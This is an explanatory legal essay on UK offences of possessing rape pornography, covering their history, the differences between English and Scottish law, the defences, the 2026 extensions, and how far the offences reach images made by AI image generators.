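# Criminalising fictional depictions of sexual violence: UK rape-pornography law and AI image generators

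## Rape pornography, the offence of possessing it, and image generators

Rape pornography is pornography that portrays rape or other non-consensual sexual penetration. Scotland's parliament voted in 2010 to criminalise possessing it, and the UK Parliament did the same for England and Wales in 2015. Both laws cover realistic images even if the people shown were consenting adults who were acting. The maximum sentence in England and Wales is three years in prison. Legislators had photographs and films in mind when they debated these offences. Image generators, AI models that produce pictures or video from a written request or another image, can now make material that looks the same without a camera or a performer.

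If a person asks an image generator for a photorealistic rape scene and it produces one in which nobody is real, should anyone be criminally liable? It could be the person who requested and kept the picture, the company whose service returned it, the developer who trained the model, or only someone who later posts it online. British legislators faced a similar question well before such software existed, and decided that the state may punish a person for keeping a realistic picture of a rape that never took place. Their offence is therefore an obvious candidate for a template.

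### Recorded, staged and generated images

The simplest reason to criminalise an image is that someone suffered when it was made. How far this reason applies depends on how the image was made.

A recorded image is a photograph or film of a real sexual assault. The victim may suffer again each time it circulates. The law professor Jonathan Clough points out in *Possession of "Extreme" Pornography* that punishing a viewer does not undo the original injury, but may lead owners to destroy their copies and may shrink the market that rewards new assaults. Courts in several countries had already accepted that reasoning for images of child abuse.

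A staged image is a photograph or film in which consenting adults act out an assault. Viewers often cannot tell whether the consent was genuine, because a performer under threat can look just like one following a script, and a seller can pass off a recording of a real assault as fiction. When the Home Office, the British interior ministry, proposed a possession offence, it wanted to protect performers, including those who had not been coerced. *Extreme Pornography*, guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service, which conducts most prosecutions in England and Wales, records the ministry's aim of protecting people who may be victims of crime in the making of such material "whether or not they notionally or genuinely consent to take part". English law does not generally accept consent as a defence to inflicting real injury, so a staged rape scene can still involve a genuine assault of another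 kind even when the performers consent.

An image generated by an AI model involves no performer who could be assaulted or coerced. If it shows a real, identifiable woman, it still has an obvious victim although nobody filmed her, and it raises different questions from a picture of someone who does not exist. Anyone who wants to punish the purely fictional picture has to find the harm outside the scene itself: in the picture's effect on viewers, in its effect on how a society regards sexual violence, or perhaps in the photographs used to build the model.

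Those photographs matter because of how a generator works. Developers train it on a very large collection of captioned pictures. In the most common design, called diffusion, they add random noise to the pictures until nothing recognisable remains, and train a neural network to remove the noise a little at a time. When a user sends a request, the software converts the words into numbers and starts from pure noise. The network then removes the noise step by step, guided by those numbers, until it has produced a picture that fits the request. It has learned what pictures of a given kind tend to look like and builds a new one, normally without looking up a stored photograph or pasting together pieces of several. The faces therefore usually belong to nobody, although models occasionally reproduce a training picture closely, and a user can supply a photograph of a real person as the starting point.

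### Making, possessing and publishing

The person in the example has at least had a picture made and kept it, and English law treats these two acts very differently.

Ormerod and Laird (2018) explain in *Obscene communication and publication offences* that making an obscene article is not in itself an offence, though people who help to produce one may share the guilt of whoever publishes it. The main exception is images of children. Under the Protection of Children Act 1978, it is a crime to make an indecent image of a child, including an artificial one, and the courts count downloading as making.

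The Court of Appeal set out the technical meaning of possession in *Okoro* (2018). According to the CPS guidance, the prosecution must show that the defendant had custody or control of the images, so that he could access them, and that he knew he had images. It does not have to show that he knew what was in them. Ignorance of the content is a matter for the defences, which the defendant must prove.

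Under the Obscene Publications Act 1959, a person publishes an obscene article by selling, lending, giving, showing or electronically transmitting it, for money or not, even to one recipient. An article is obscene if it tends to "deprave and corrupt" the people likely to come across it. The CPS's *Obscene Publications* guidance cites a 2012 case, *Smith*, in which the Court of Appeal applied the Act to an explicit online conversation about fantasies. The maximum sentence for publication is five years, compared with three for possessing rape pornography.

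A person who uses an image generator to make a picture and saves the file commits the possession offence if the picture meets the offence's conditions, because they have the file and know they have it. Having generated the picture makes no difference to that charge. If they send it to a friend, they may also have published it.

The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) classifies films and videos, including the pornography that shops sell on disc, and breaking the video classification rules is an offence. Owning a classified work is not a possession offence, even if one scene would have been illegal by itself, but the protection ends if someone extracts that scene for sexual arousal. The legal scholar Susan Edwards (2026), in *A festival of cruelty*, mentions two films with prolonged or brutal rape scenes, *Baise-moi* and *Irreversible*, that both hold certificates. An image that someone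 generates at home has no certificate and no prospect of getting one, so this protection does not cover it. The Board's work on pornography is mostly offline. In a statement reposted by the website Melon Farmers, it said it had 40 years' experience of this work and offered to take on a formal role in auditing online pornography.

### From the Longhurst murder to the 2015 amendment

For most of the twentieth century, Western countries restricted the sale of obscene material but not its possession. In 1969 the United States Supreme Court struck down a Georgia law against mere possession, on the ground that the state had no business inquiring into the contents of a person's library. England and Wales made an exception for indecent images of children in 1988, and made the next one after a murder.

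In 2003 Graham Coutts strangled Jane Longhurst, a music teacher and a friend of his girlfriend. He claimed that she had died by accident during consensual sex. Two juries rejected that account, the second at a retrial in 2007 after a successful appeal. Prosecutors showed that before the killing he had visited websites with images of strangulation and rape. The court admitted this evidence to rebut the defence of accident, and Clough notes that prosecutors called no expert to testify that the images had caused the crime. Liz Longhurst, the victim's mother, campaigned for a ban on such websites, and in 2005 the Home Office and the Scottish Executive consulted the public on a possession offence. Opinion was sharply divided, but Parliament enacted section 63 of the *Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008*, which took effect in January 2009 and made it a crime to possess an "extreme pornographic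 image". The United Kingdom was the first country in Europe to punish simple possession of obscene material involving adults.

Clough thinks the law targets viewers less because of harm than because the police could no longer reach the publishers. Prosecution figures are consistent with this. Obscenity prosecutions in the UK fell from 309 in 1994 to 39 in 2003, although changing police priorities played a part, since prosecutions over images of child abuse rose from 93 to 1,890 in the same years. In 2013 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British body that takes reports of illegal online content, received 3,209 reports of allegedly obscene adult material and judged only seven to be both criminally obscene and hosted in the UK. A possession offence lets police act against someone within their reach when the website is abroad. The same reasoning applies easily to an image generator on a foreign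 server, and even more easily to one that runs on the user's own computer.

The *Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008* did not mention rape. Its list covered threats to life, serious injury to the breasts, genitals or anus, and sexual acts with corpses or animals. A picture of a rape was covered only if it also fell into one of those categories. The Act's official notes give the example of a sexual assault in which the attacker threatens the victim with a weapon. Two legal academics, Clare McGlynn and Erika Rackley, criticised the omission in 2009. Durham University's *Regulation of Extreme Pornography* reports that the Act left out the vast majority of pornographic images of rape, and that their research helped women's organisations in Scotland campaign for a wider law. The Scottish Parliament passed an offence in 2010 that expressly included rape.

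In England and Wales, people disagreed about whether selling such material was illegal. In January 2012, in *R v Peacock*, a London jury acquitted a man of publishing obscene articles after he had sold DVDs of hardcore gay pornography. A jury gives no reasons and its acquittal binds no later court, so the verdict does not prove that the 1959 Act allowed the sale of rape pornography, although some commentators have since treated it as proof. The government did not think the Act allowed it. In the *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015 Circular 2015/01* (2015), the Ministry of Justice described the extended possession offence as applying only to material that was already illegal to publish. *Peacock* did show that prosecutors could not count on a jury to find explicit material depraving.

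On 7 June 2013 the charity Rape Crisis South London wrote an open letter to the prime minister, David Cameron, about what it regarded as a loophole. According to the government fact sheet *Extension of the offence of Extreme Pornography*, the campaigners wanted a ban on possessing images of actual rapes and of rapes simulated by consenting performers, because they believed both glorified sexual violence. More than 72,000 people signed a petition in support. Cameron announced on 22 July that the government would close the loophole, and a bill followed in February 2014. Section 37 of the *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015* added rape and other non-consensual penetration to the 2008 list for England and Wales from 13 April 2015. Northern Ireland followed in May 2016. Parliament has since added offences covering strangulation and some other themes, which took effect in England and Wales on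 6 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* (2026).

### Real assaults are covered too

The 2015 amendment covers real as well as simulated acts. The official notes to the *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015* describe the new category as covering any image of the relevant kind "irrespective of whether the act is real or simulated". The ministry's circular gives the same reading, which is also what campaigners had asked for. A common mistake is to think that the offence applies only to consensual, simulated material, so that a person may lawfully keep a film of an actual rape but not a simulated one. Critics have made much of this supposed gap, which would be perverse if it existed.

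The mistake probably arose because some recordings of real assaults do fall outside the offence. Section 63 covers only extreme pornographic images, and an image is pornographic only if it must reasonably be assumed to have been produced solely or principally for sexual arousal. If a security camera in a car park records a rape, nobody would suppose that the footage was produced for that purpose. Keeping a copy is therefore not an offence under section 63, though other laws may apply.

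If a rapist films his attack for his own later gratification, or to sell to people who enjoy such films, a jury could readily conclude that the film's main purpose was sexual arousal. He and anyone else who knowingly keeps a copy would then risk conviction. The defence for people who took part in the act would not help him, because he would have to prove that the act was consensual. But a film he made mainly to humiliate or blackmail the victim might fail the arousal test, even though it records the same crime and does her the same harm.

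Whether an image is pornographic does not depend on the motives of the person who keeps it. In *Baddiel* (2016), a man had received images in unsolicited WhatsApp messages, and the Court of Appeal held that how he came to receive them was irrelevant to whether they were pornographic. Under CPS guidance, a defendant's own arousal is also irrelevant, so CCTV footage of assaults does not become pornography because a man collects it for sexual excitement. Where an image belongs to a series, however, the court also considers the series, so a scene in a serious documentary can fall outside the offence.

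Section 63 also covers images made without a camera, because the 2008 Act's definition of an image includes moving or still images "produced by any means". The 2015 Act that extended the law to rape pornography also created an offence of disclosing private sexual photographs to cause distress. The ministry explained in its circular that this offence excluded wholly computer-generated pictures, however lifelike, because it did not believe that they could do as much harm as recordings of real private events. Parliament made no such exception for rape pornography. McGlynn and Rackley, who supported the reform, called for a wholesale review of pornography law in The Conversation (2014), while the bill was still before Parliament. They wanted the review to settle difficulties including the meaning of possession and "increasingly realistic computer generated images".

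## The offences in England and Wales and in Scotland, element by element

The offence in England and Wales is in section 63 of the *Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008*. It covers possession of a pornographic and obscene image that explicitly and realistically portrays one of several listed acts. A reasonable person looking at the image must also think that the people in it are real. The prosecution must prove all of these elements. If it fails to prove one, the defendant is not guilty and does not need a defence.

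Scotland's offence, section 51A of the Civic Government (Scotland) Act 1982, came into force in March 2011. It has much the same structure as the offence in England and Wales, but some differences in wording matter for generated images.

Scotland's law, like section 63, covers images made without a camera and stored data that is "capable of conversion" into an image. This clearly includes an ordinary picture file on a phone, but an AI model is harder to fit into the definition. It is stored data and may be able to produce an illegal picture, but it normally contains no particular picture until someone sends it a request.

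### Pornographic purpose and obscenity

The two laws have nearly identical sexual-arousal tests for whether an image is pornographic. The magistrates or jury apply this test by looking at the image, and the CPS does not expect courts to admit expert evidence on the point.

When a picture is part of a series, the court also considers the rest of the series, which can count against a defendant as well as help him. The official notes to the *Criminal Justice and Licensing (Scotland) Act 2010*, which created the Scottish offence, say that a picture that does not look pornographic by itself may become so in context, and that the series need not tell a story but may simply have a recurring theme. A folder of pictures generated on one theme could therefore supply context for each picture in it. Scottish courts may also consider any accompanying sound.

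The two offences differ more on obscenity. In England and Wales the image must be "grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise of an obscene character". According to the CPS, these are ordinary English words, and "obscene" here means something like repulsive, filthy or lewd. A jury can convict without considering the image's effect on anyone, unlike under the "deprave and corrupt" test in the Obscene Publications Act 1959.

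In Scotland the image must be "obscene". The official notes link this to an older offence of selling obscene material, so possessing an image is an offence only if selling it was already illegal. The government wanted the same limit in England, but the wording of section 63 does not guarantee it. A jury could convict someone for possessing a picture it found disgusting, even if another jury, applying the test in the Obscene Publications Act 1959, had acquitted the person who sold it.

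The obscenity requirement probably makes little practical difference to a prosecution for rape pornography. Jurors who have already concluded that an image shows an explicit, realistic rape and was produced for sexual arousal are likely to find it obscene too.

### Explicitness and the listed acts

Neither law defines "explicit". The Scottish notes say that the viewer must be able to see the act clearly, so a film that cuts away before an assault, or only implies that one has happened, should fall outside both offences. The image must also be realistic, which according to the notes means lifelike and convincing.

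The English rape category has two parts, which correspond roughly to the crimes of rape and assault by penetration. The first covers non-consensual penetration of the vagina, anus or mouth with a penis. The second covers non-consensual sexual penetration of the vagina or anus with another part of the body or with an object. Penetration counts as a continuing act from entry to withdrawal, so the category also includes scenes in which someone stops consenting partway through and the other person continues.

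Images of sexual assault without penetration are not in this category, however violent or humiliating the assault looks. Possessing them can still be illegal if they show something covered by another heading, such as an act that threatens a person's life.

The Scottish wording, "rape or other non-consensual penetrative sexual activity", does not list parts of the body and is probably slightly wider than the English wording. For example, the English wording leaves out forced penetration of the mouth with an object, but the Scottish wording could cover it if the act was sexual.

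The two laws differ more in their injury categories. The English category covers only injuries to the anus, breasts or genitals, while the Scottish one covers severe injury to any part of the body. A pornographic image of someone's face being badly cut would therefore fall within the Scottish category, but in England it would have to qualify under another category.

### Portrayed non-consent

A still picture of penetration can look the same whether or not the person shown is willing. The prosecution has to prove that the image portrays a lack of consent, and neither law lists the signs a court should look for.

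When Scottish courts decide what an image depicts, they may consider how someone has described it, any accompanying sounds and, where the image belongs to a story, the context the story provides. The law refers to how the image "is or was described", so a court could consider a description that is not part of the image, such as the title a website once gave a film, even if the defendant later renamed the file.

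Section 63 contains no rule allowing a court to use a title or caption to decide what an image portrays. It allows a court to consider the rest of a series when deciding whether an image is pornographic, but does not extend this to deciding what the image portrays. Whether English prosecutors can rely on a title or caption therefore depends on the general rules of evidence. Even if the court admits the title, the defence can argue that it shows how somebody marketed the picture, not what it portrays.

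This difference could matter for generated images because users normally start by describing the picture they want. In Scotland, a prosecutor could argue that a written request for a rape scene is a description of the resulting picture, even though the user wrote it before the picture existed. In England and Wales, the same request would be good evidence of what the user wanted, but it would not turn a picture in which both people appear willing into a picture of rape.

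What the performers actually agreed to is irrelevant to this element in both countries. It matters only to the participant defence.

### The real-person test

English law separately requires that a reasonable person looking at the image would think the persons were real. This test concerns the people, not the act, so a viewer may be confident that nobody was raped and still think the performers are real people.

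Section 51A has no such test. The closest equivalent is in the official explanatory notes, according to which the words "explicit" and "realistic" require that the act "appear to a reasonable person to be real". Explanatory notes are not part of the law, though courts can use them to interpret it, and this note is about whether the act looks real. The English offence would not cover a computer animation with lifelike movement and injuries but obviously artificial characters. A Scottish prosecutor could at least argue that such a depiction was realistic, although the notes would make that argument difficult.

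In 2026 the UK Parliament passed a separate Scottish offence covering images of strangulation which, unlike section 51A, expressly includes the real-person test. A defendant charged under section 51A might argue that the test was always implicit in the word "realistic". The prosecution might reply that legislators write the test into an offence when they want it to apply.

| | England and Wales (section 63) | Scotland (section 51A) |
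|---|---|---|
| Pornographic purpose | Solely or principally for sexual arousal, judged from the image and its series | The same, with accompanying sounds |
| Obscenity | Grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene, in the ordinary sense | Obscene, in line with the existing offence of selling obscene material |
| Manner | Explicit and realistic | Explicit and realistic |
| Sexual violence | Specified forms of non-consensual penetration | Rape or other non-consensual penetrative sexual activity |
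| Injury | Serious injury to the anus, breasts or genitals | Severe injury to any part of the body |
| Descriptions, sounds and story as evidence of the act | No express rule | Expressly allowed |
| Real-person test | Yes | Not in the section; the notes refer to an act that appears real |
| Participant defence after sharing the image with an outsider | Still available | No longer available |
| Maximum sentence for rape pornography | Three years | Three years |

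Northern Ireland shares section 63 with England and Wales. Since it adopted the rape category in 2016, the definition, the real-person test and the defences have been the same in substance. The maximum sentence is also three years, although a magistrates' court in Northern Ireland can impose no more than six months.

### Classified works and extracts

Section 64 contains the English exclusion for classified works. The BBFC certificate may have been issued before or after the offence came into force. Technical defects, accidental changes and added advertisements do not affect the exclusion, so someone who recorded a certified film from television is still protected if the recording includes the commercials.

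The exception for extracts made for sexual arousal applies even to a single frame. A man can lawfully own a certified drama on disc, but he may commit an offence if he saves only its rape scene to a folder of pornography. Although the images are identical, they now appear to have been separated from the film for sexual arousal.

Section 51B of the Scottish Act contains a similar exclusion. According to the official notes, a court deciding why someone made an extract can consider its sound and context, and how the defendant stored and described it.

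Despite the exclusion, the BBFC must take account of any duty to have regard to the criminal law, including section 63, when it decides whether a video is suitable for a certificate. The exclusion protects members of the public who rely on that decision, so they do not have to judge each scene for themselves.

### The general defences

Three defences are open to anyone in England and Wales whom prosecutors charge with possessing an extreme pornographic image. Under section 65, it is a defence that the person:

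- had a legitimate reason for possessing the image;
- had not seen it, and neither knew nor had any cause to suspect that it was an extreme pornographic image; or
- received it without having asked for it, and did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

Section 51C of the *Civic Government (Scotland) Act 1982* contains the same three defences. In both countries the accused must prove the defence on the balance of probabilities, while the prosecution must prove the elements of the offence beyond reasonable doubt.

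Neither law defines "legitimate reason". The CPS guidance mentions people who need an image for their work, presumably including police officers and content moderators. A researcher who tests whether an image generator will produce illegal material has a plausible claim, but would have to persuade a court of it after being charged. Parliament has recently given ministers the power to create a clearer defence, under both section 63 and its Scottish counterpart, for people they authorise to do such testing.

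The other two defences offer little help to somebody who deliberately generates a rape scene, because that person asked for the image and had every reason to suspect what it would show. The defences may be more useful to somebody who asks for an innocent picture and gets an illegal one. If the software saves a batch of pictures that the user never opens, the second defence could apply. If the user opens the picture and promptly deletes it, the third might apply. However, it is uncertain whether a generator "sends" a picture to the person running it, or whether a request for a different picture counts as a prior request.

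### The participant defence

Section 66 adds a defence for people who took part in what the image shows. For rape pornography, the defendant must prove that he or she directly participated in the act, that nobody suffered non-consensual harm, and that the penetration was in fact consensual. The official notes to the *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015* specify that consent must have been given freely by a person with the capacity to give it.

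"Non-consensual harm" includes both harm that a person did not agree to and harm that the law does not allow anyone to agree to. If a couple film themselves acting out a rape and one of them suffers an injury of the second kind, the defence fails even if the injured partner wanted it.

Scotland's defence also requires direct participation, and the accused must show that the act did not actually involve non-consensual activity. But participants lose the defence if they show, give or offer to sell the image to anyone who did not take part. According to the official notes, the defence is for people who keep such images for their own private use, and it does not cover a person who only watched or filmed.

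Section 66 has no rule about sharing. An English performer who sends the film to a friend can still use the participant defence to a charge of possession, although sending it may be a publication offence. The friend cannot use the defence if charged with possessing the film.

The performers' consent is therefore no defence for viewers. Suppose a man buys a staged rape film from a studio that holds signed contracts and recorded interviews in which the performers say they were happy with the scene. Proving that everyone consented would not help him, because the offence depends on what the film portrays. He cannot use the participant defence because he was not in the film. If the interviews were part of the film, he could at least argue that it portrayed a performance, but he would then be disputing the elements of the offence, not raising a defence based on consent.

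The performers may keep their own copies, but a camera operator who was present throughout may not, even though the operator knows more about their consent than any customer could. This is explicit in the Scottish notes, and section 66's requirement of direct participation leads to the same result.

A person who generates an image cannot use the defence either. The act portrayed never took place, so the user did not directly participate in it by typing a request, and cannot prove that the penetration was "in fact consensual". Even a couple who upload their own photographs and ask a generator to show them acting out a rape fantasy would probably be outside the wording, although they could have relied on section 66 if they had filmed the same scene.

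It is odd that section 66 may give a defence to a couple who record themselves but gives none to a person who uses an image generator. The defence exists because the people in an image may not have been harmed, and nobody can be harmed in a scene that never happened. Parliament wrote section 66 in 2008, when making a realistic image of two people nearly always required two people to be present.

### Penalties

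In England and Wales, the three-year maximum prison sentence for rape pornography also applies to images of life-threatening acts or serious injury, but the maximum is two years if the image portrays only sexual acts with corpses or animals. The court can impose a fine instead of or as well as prison. Less serious cases can stay in a magistrates' court, which has lower sentencing limits. In Scotland, the maximum is three years for every category, or 12 months under its simpler summary procedure.

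After a conviction in England and Wales, a court can take away the device on which the offender kept the images, and an adult sentenced to two years or more has to register with the police as a sex offender. In Scotland, an offender has to register only if the sentence is more than 12 months and the court considers registration appropriate.

A prosecution under section 63 can begin in England and Wales only with the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, who heads the CPS. Any Crown Prosecutor can give that consent on the Director's behalf, which weakens the safeguard, but the CPS tells its prosecutors to consider each case specifically before giving it.

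When Scotland created its possession offence, it also raised the maximum sentence for selling or distributing obscene material from three years to five if the material includes an extreme pornographic image. England and Wales have no specific offence of publishing rape pornography, so prosecutors there use the Obscene Publications Act 1959, which also has a five-year maximum.

### The offences added in November 2026

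The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* applies the structure of section 63 to three more subjects: strangulation or suffocation, sex between certain relatives, and sexual activity in which one of the people is under 16 or pretends to be.

The newer offences reuse much of the older law. The image must be pornographic as defined in section 63, the portrayal must be explicit and realistic, and a reasonable person must think the people are real. Classified works are exempt, the three general defences to possession apply, and the Director of Public Prosecutions must consent to any prosecution. A minister told the House of Lords that the strangulation offence can cover AI-generated images, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

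| | Strangulation or suffocation | Sex between relatives | Under-16s |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the image portrays | One person strangling or suffocating another | Penetrative sex between people who are, or are pretending to be, related | Sexual activity in which someone is, or is pretending to be, under 16 |
| Sound and other associated information | No express rule | The court takes it into account | The court takes it into account |
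| Extra point that a participant must prove | None | The participants were not related in a prohibited way | Nobody in the act was under 16 |
| Maximum for possession | Two years | Two years | Three years |
| Maximum for publication | Five years | Five years | Five years |

In every case a participant must also prove that they took part directly and that there was no non-consensual harm. A person who generated the image again cannot do this.

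"Strangulation" and "suffocation" have their ordinary meanings. According to the Ministry of Justice's guidance, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), strangulation generally means putting pressure on someone's neck, and suffocation means depriving someone of air in a way that affects their breathing, for instance by covering the nose and mouth. Section 63 already covered strangulation that threatened a person's life. The new offence does not require proof of a threat to life, and magistrates who acquit a defendant under section 63 can convict them of the new offence instead.

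The offence concerning relatives covers parents, grandparents, children, grandchildren, siblings, half-siblings, uncles, aunts, nephews and nieces, as well as adoptive parents and children. It covers step-relatives and foster relatives only if at least one of the people is, or is pretending to be, under 18.

The most important difference between the new offences and the rape category is that the new offences have no obscenity element. A jury has to find only that the image is pornographic and realistically shows the prohibited theme, not that it is disgusting or grossly offensive. The government no longer has to claim, as it did in 2015, that it is only punishing possession of material that was already illegal to publish.

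Parliament also created matching publication offences. Publishing includes giving an image to one other person or making it available by any means. Sharing a strangulation scene is therefore now covered by a fairly specific offence, whereas sharing a rape scene still falls under the 1959 Act, which asks whether the material tends to deprave and corrupt. Participants have a defence to publication only if they shared the image with no one except other participants, which is similar to the Scottish rule for rape pornography.

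The offences concerning relatives and under-16s expressly cover fiction, because they include people who are "pretending" to be related or under 16. Performers do not count as pretending if it is "fanciful" that they are actually related in the way they claim, or actually under 16. For example, if two performers of about the same age claim to be grandmother and grandson, the claim may be too implausible to count. The rape category has no comparable rule for performances that nobody could believe.

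For these two offences, the court also considers sound and information associated with the image, such as a title, if the defendant possessed it or published it with the image. Parliament needed this rule because a family relationship is rarely visible. Lack of consent can also be hard to see, but Parliament did not add the rule to section 63. Defence lawyers may now argue that the omission was deliberate and that the jury in a rape-pornography case should judge the picture without its caption.

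The law made no exemption for people who already had such images. In its guidance, the ministry described possession as a continuing act and told owners to delete the material permanently before the offences took effect on 6 November. It considers that possession can include keeping a file in a personal cloud account.

The offences concerning relatives and under-16s apply only in England and Wales. The strangulation offence will cover the whole of the United Kingdom, but the Scottish Ministers will choose when it starts in Scotland, and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice will choose when it starts there. The Scottish defence is narrower. Participants must prove that nobody was actually strangled or suffocated, so a couple who film real but consensual strangulation could have a defence in England but not in Scotland.

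## What "realistic" and "clearly actors" mean

An image is illegal to possess under section 63 only if it portrays the act "in an explicit and realistic way". While Parliament was extending the offence to rape pornography in 2014, MPs and peers argued repeatedly about whether those words covered scenes played by actors. They confused whether the people in an image look real with whether the act looks real.

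### Real-looking people and real-looking acts

In English law, the real-person test applies to the people in an image and the realism requirement applies to the act, so an image can satisfy one and fail the other. The table assumes that the image meets every other condition of the offence.

| | The act looks real | The act does not look real |
|---|---|---|
| The people look real | A convincing staged scene, or a photorealistic generated one: section 63 covers both | A badly acted scene: probably not covered, but open to argument |
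| The people do not look real | An animation with lifelike movement and obviously artificial characters: not covered | A crude cartoon: not covered |

The staged scene and the generated one share a cell because both questions are about appearance. Neither depends on whether anyone used a camera.

Saying that an act "looks real" can mean either that it seems lifelike or that viewers believe it actually happened. Someone watching a famous actor die in a war film can find the death very realistic while knowing that the actor is unharmed. If "realistic" means lifelike, a rape scene can meet the requirement even when every viewer recognises the performers. If viewers must believe that a rape took place, recognising the performers could take the film outside the offence.

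The wording of section 63 favours the first sense. Parliament asked whether a reasonable person "would think" the people in the image were real, but set no such test for the act. The official notes to the Scottish offence refer to an act that appears real, which is closer to the second sense.

The participant defence is further evidence that the offence covers acting. In Northern Ireland's version, *Possession of pornographic images of rape and assault by penetration*, the defendant must show that what the image portrays as non-consensual was "in fact consensual". Performers would not need this defence if the offence covered only real rapes. But the defence does not settle which sense of "realistic" is right, because performers in a scene that viewers mistook for real would need it under either sense.

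Bad acting makes it harder to decide whether an image is realistic, because in hardcore pornography the penetration is usually real and the performers are acting only the lack of consent. A prosecutor could argue that footage of real penetration is realistic by nature, and that the image need only portray the lack of consent, even if unconvincingly. The defence would reply that section 63 describes a single act, non-consensual penetration, and that the image must portray all of it realistically. The defence's reading fits the wording better, but it means that a film may fall outside the law because one of the performers is a poor actor.

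A silly plot should matter much less than poor acting, because the realism requirement applies to the act, not the story. A film can have a ridiculous premise and still show an assault that looks convincing.

### David Austin's evidence to MPs

The phrase "clearly actors" comes from evidence that David Austin, then the BBFC's assistant director, gave on 13 March 2014 to the committee of MPs examining the Criminal Justice and Courts Bill. The anti-censorship website Melon Farmers reproduces the exchange in its *UK Parliament Watch* (2014). Austin explained that the BBFC had an interest in clause 16, on rape pornography, because the law forbids it to classify anything illegal. Dan Jarvis, a Labour member of the committee, then asked whether the Bill as drafted would miss any sexually violent material.

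Austin replied that it would. His first example was pornography with "clearly fictional depictions of rape", in which the participants are "clearly actors, acting to a script". He said such works could include relentless aggression, threats with weapons and forced sex. Whether the new law covered them would depend on how people interpreted realism. He thought they had interpreted it very narrowly in the past, but he understood that the government would amend the Bill's explanatory notes on this point.

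He went on to list other material that the Bill might miss:

- scenes of abducted people struggling against their bonds, with no other context;
- scenes in which a dominant character grooms an adult who looks young;
- animation, including hentai, a Japanese pornographic genre that sometimes shows forced sex; and
- scenes that lead the viewer to believe a rape is taking place without showing penetration.

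Most of these gaps have little to do with realism. An abduction scene without penetration does not show one of the listed acts, so better acting would not bring it within the rape category. A scene that hides the penetration is not explicit. For obviously drawn characters, the real-person test is a more serious obstacle to prosecution than the one Austin raised, that a court could find animation unrealistic.

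Austin described where the Bill was narrower than the BBFC's practice. He told MPs that the BBFC cut abduction, grooming and animated scenes from pornography, and that it removed implied rape scenes even though they were acted. When Jarvis asked whether the Bill should name these types of material, Austin pointed out that the Bill created an offence of possession, whereas the BBFC's cuts controlled supply. He said the government planned separate legislation to apply the BBFC's standards to video-on-demand services based in the UK.

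Some of the press coverage misrepresented this evidence. IBTimes UK reported that a senior film censor had called rape pornography "acceptable" if it was unconvincing, but Austin had said only that possessing some of it might remain legal. The *Daily Express*, which Melon Farmers also quotes, came closer when it reported that actors who were clearly following a script could avoid falling foul of the Bill. That was still slightly wrong, because the offence is possessing the film, not acting in it.

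Labour's shadow ministers used the gap to argue for a wider law. In an article that Melon Farmers excerpted, they warned that poor acting could keep a hardcore film of a rape at gunpoint outside the ban, even if the victim cried and protested throughout. They added that all pornography might be considered badly acted. If that were true and juries interpreted "realistic" strictly, the new category would cover little except recordings of real assaults.

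The government clearly did not want that result. McGlynn and Rackley, in the New Statesman (2014), quoted David Cameron's original promise, which was aimed particularly at violent pornography that "depicts simulated rape". The Ministry of Justice's impact assessment, *Extension to the Extreme Pornography Possession offence* (2014), completed five weeks before Austin gave evidence, described his undertaking as covering "images of real or simulated rape". Officials recognised that anti-censorship groups might object on behalf of couples who staged rape scenarios by consent, and they offered the participant defence as a partial answer. A law confined to recordings of real rapes would not have affected those couples.

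### Attempts to add the word "simulated"

The committee debated the clause on 18 March, five days after Austin's evidence. Jarvis proposed an amendment stating that the offence covered simulated rape. Jeremy Wright, a justice minister, said this was unnecessary because the clause already covered "real or simulated non-consensual penetration". He promised instead to look again at the explanatory notes and make it clearer that the offence covered both staged and real depictions.

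Jarvis had also proposed two much broader changes. The first would have extended the offence to any sexual activity with a real or apparent lack of consent. Wright objected that this could criminalise possessing pictures of unwanted kissing or touching. The second would have added depictions of incest, adults made to look under 18, and sexual threats, humiliation or abuse. Wright said that he found such material distasteful, but that the law "should be slow to intervene in simple possession". He told MPs that the government had never intended section 63 to cover everything the BBFC would refuse to classify. Jarvis withdrew all three amendments.

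The argument resumed in the House of Lords at the second reading on 30 June. The Labour peer Baroness Thornton said that a promise about explanatory notes might not be enough, and she wanted the Bill itself to say that it covered real and simulated images (Hansard, Parliament's official report, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Criminal Justice and Courts Bill Debate*, 2014). The BBFC then showed a group of peers examples of material it had refused to classify, and Thornton brought a set of amendments on 21 July.

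Her amendment 36C would have replaced the words "in an explicit and realistic way" with "real or simulated depictions of" the listed acts. According to the Hansard text in Parallel Parliament's *Criminal Justice and Courts Bill Debate* (2014), she presented this as a clarification, arguing that "realistic" already meant resembling or simulating real life. For example, she had little doubt that section 63's ban on realistic images of sex with a corpse applied when the "dead" person was alive. She also cited the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, which uses "realistic images" in a similar way in its article on child pornography.

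The amendment would have removed the requirements that the image be realistic and explicit, which goes beyond clarifying the law. A badly acted rape scene is still a simulated rape, so the offence would have covered the images in the top right-hand cell of the table. It might also have covered scenes that only implied penetration. Thornton later apologised that her amendments were not "as competent as they should be".

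Baroness Howe of Idlicote, an independent crossbench peer, supported the amendment because the use of computer-generated images was increasing, a concern that has become more important since. She asked ministers to make it clear that the offence covered these images. The government had already changed the notes, but she thought the wording of the statute would be "the key issue" once a case reached court. According to Parallel Parliament's *Criminal Justice and Courts Bill* (2014), she compared section 63 with the Protection of Children Act 1978, which expressly covers "pseudo-photographs", meaning images that appear to be photographs.

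Section 63 already covered images made without a camera, but Howe's comparison showed that a court applying the 1978 Act asks whether the whole image looks like a photograph, while under section 63 it must ask separately whether the people look real and whether the act does. A picture that anyone would mistake for a photograph could therefore fall outside section 63 because the act looks fake.

In the same debate, the Liberal Democrat peer Baroness Barker described a cartoon that the BBFC had shown to peers. She said that nobody could have thought it was real, but that what it showed was "truly gruesome" and the BBFC had not classified it. She said the peers had kept coming back to whether something was real, was realistic, or could be assumed to be real. These are three different tests, because the cartoon was neither real nor likely to be mistaken for real, while a convincing staged scene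 is realistic whether or not anyone assumes it is real.

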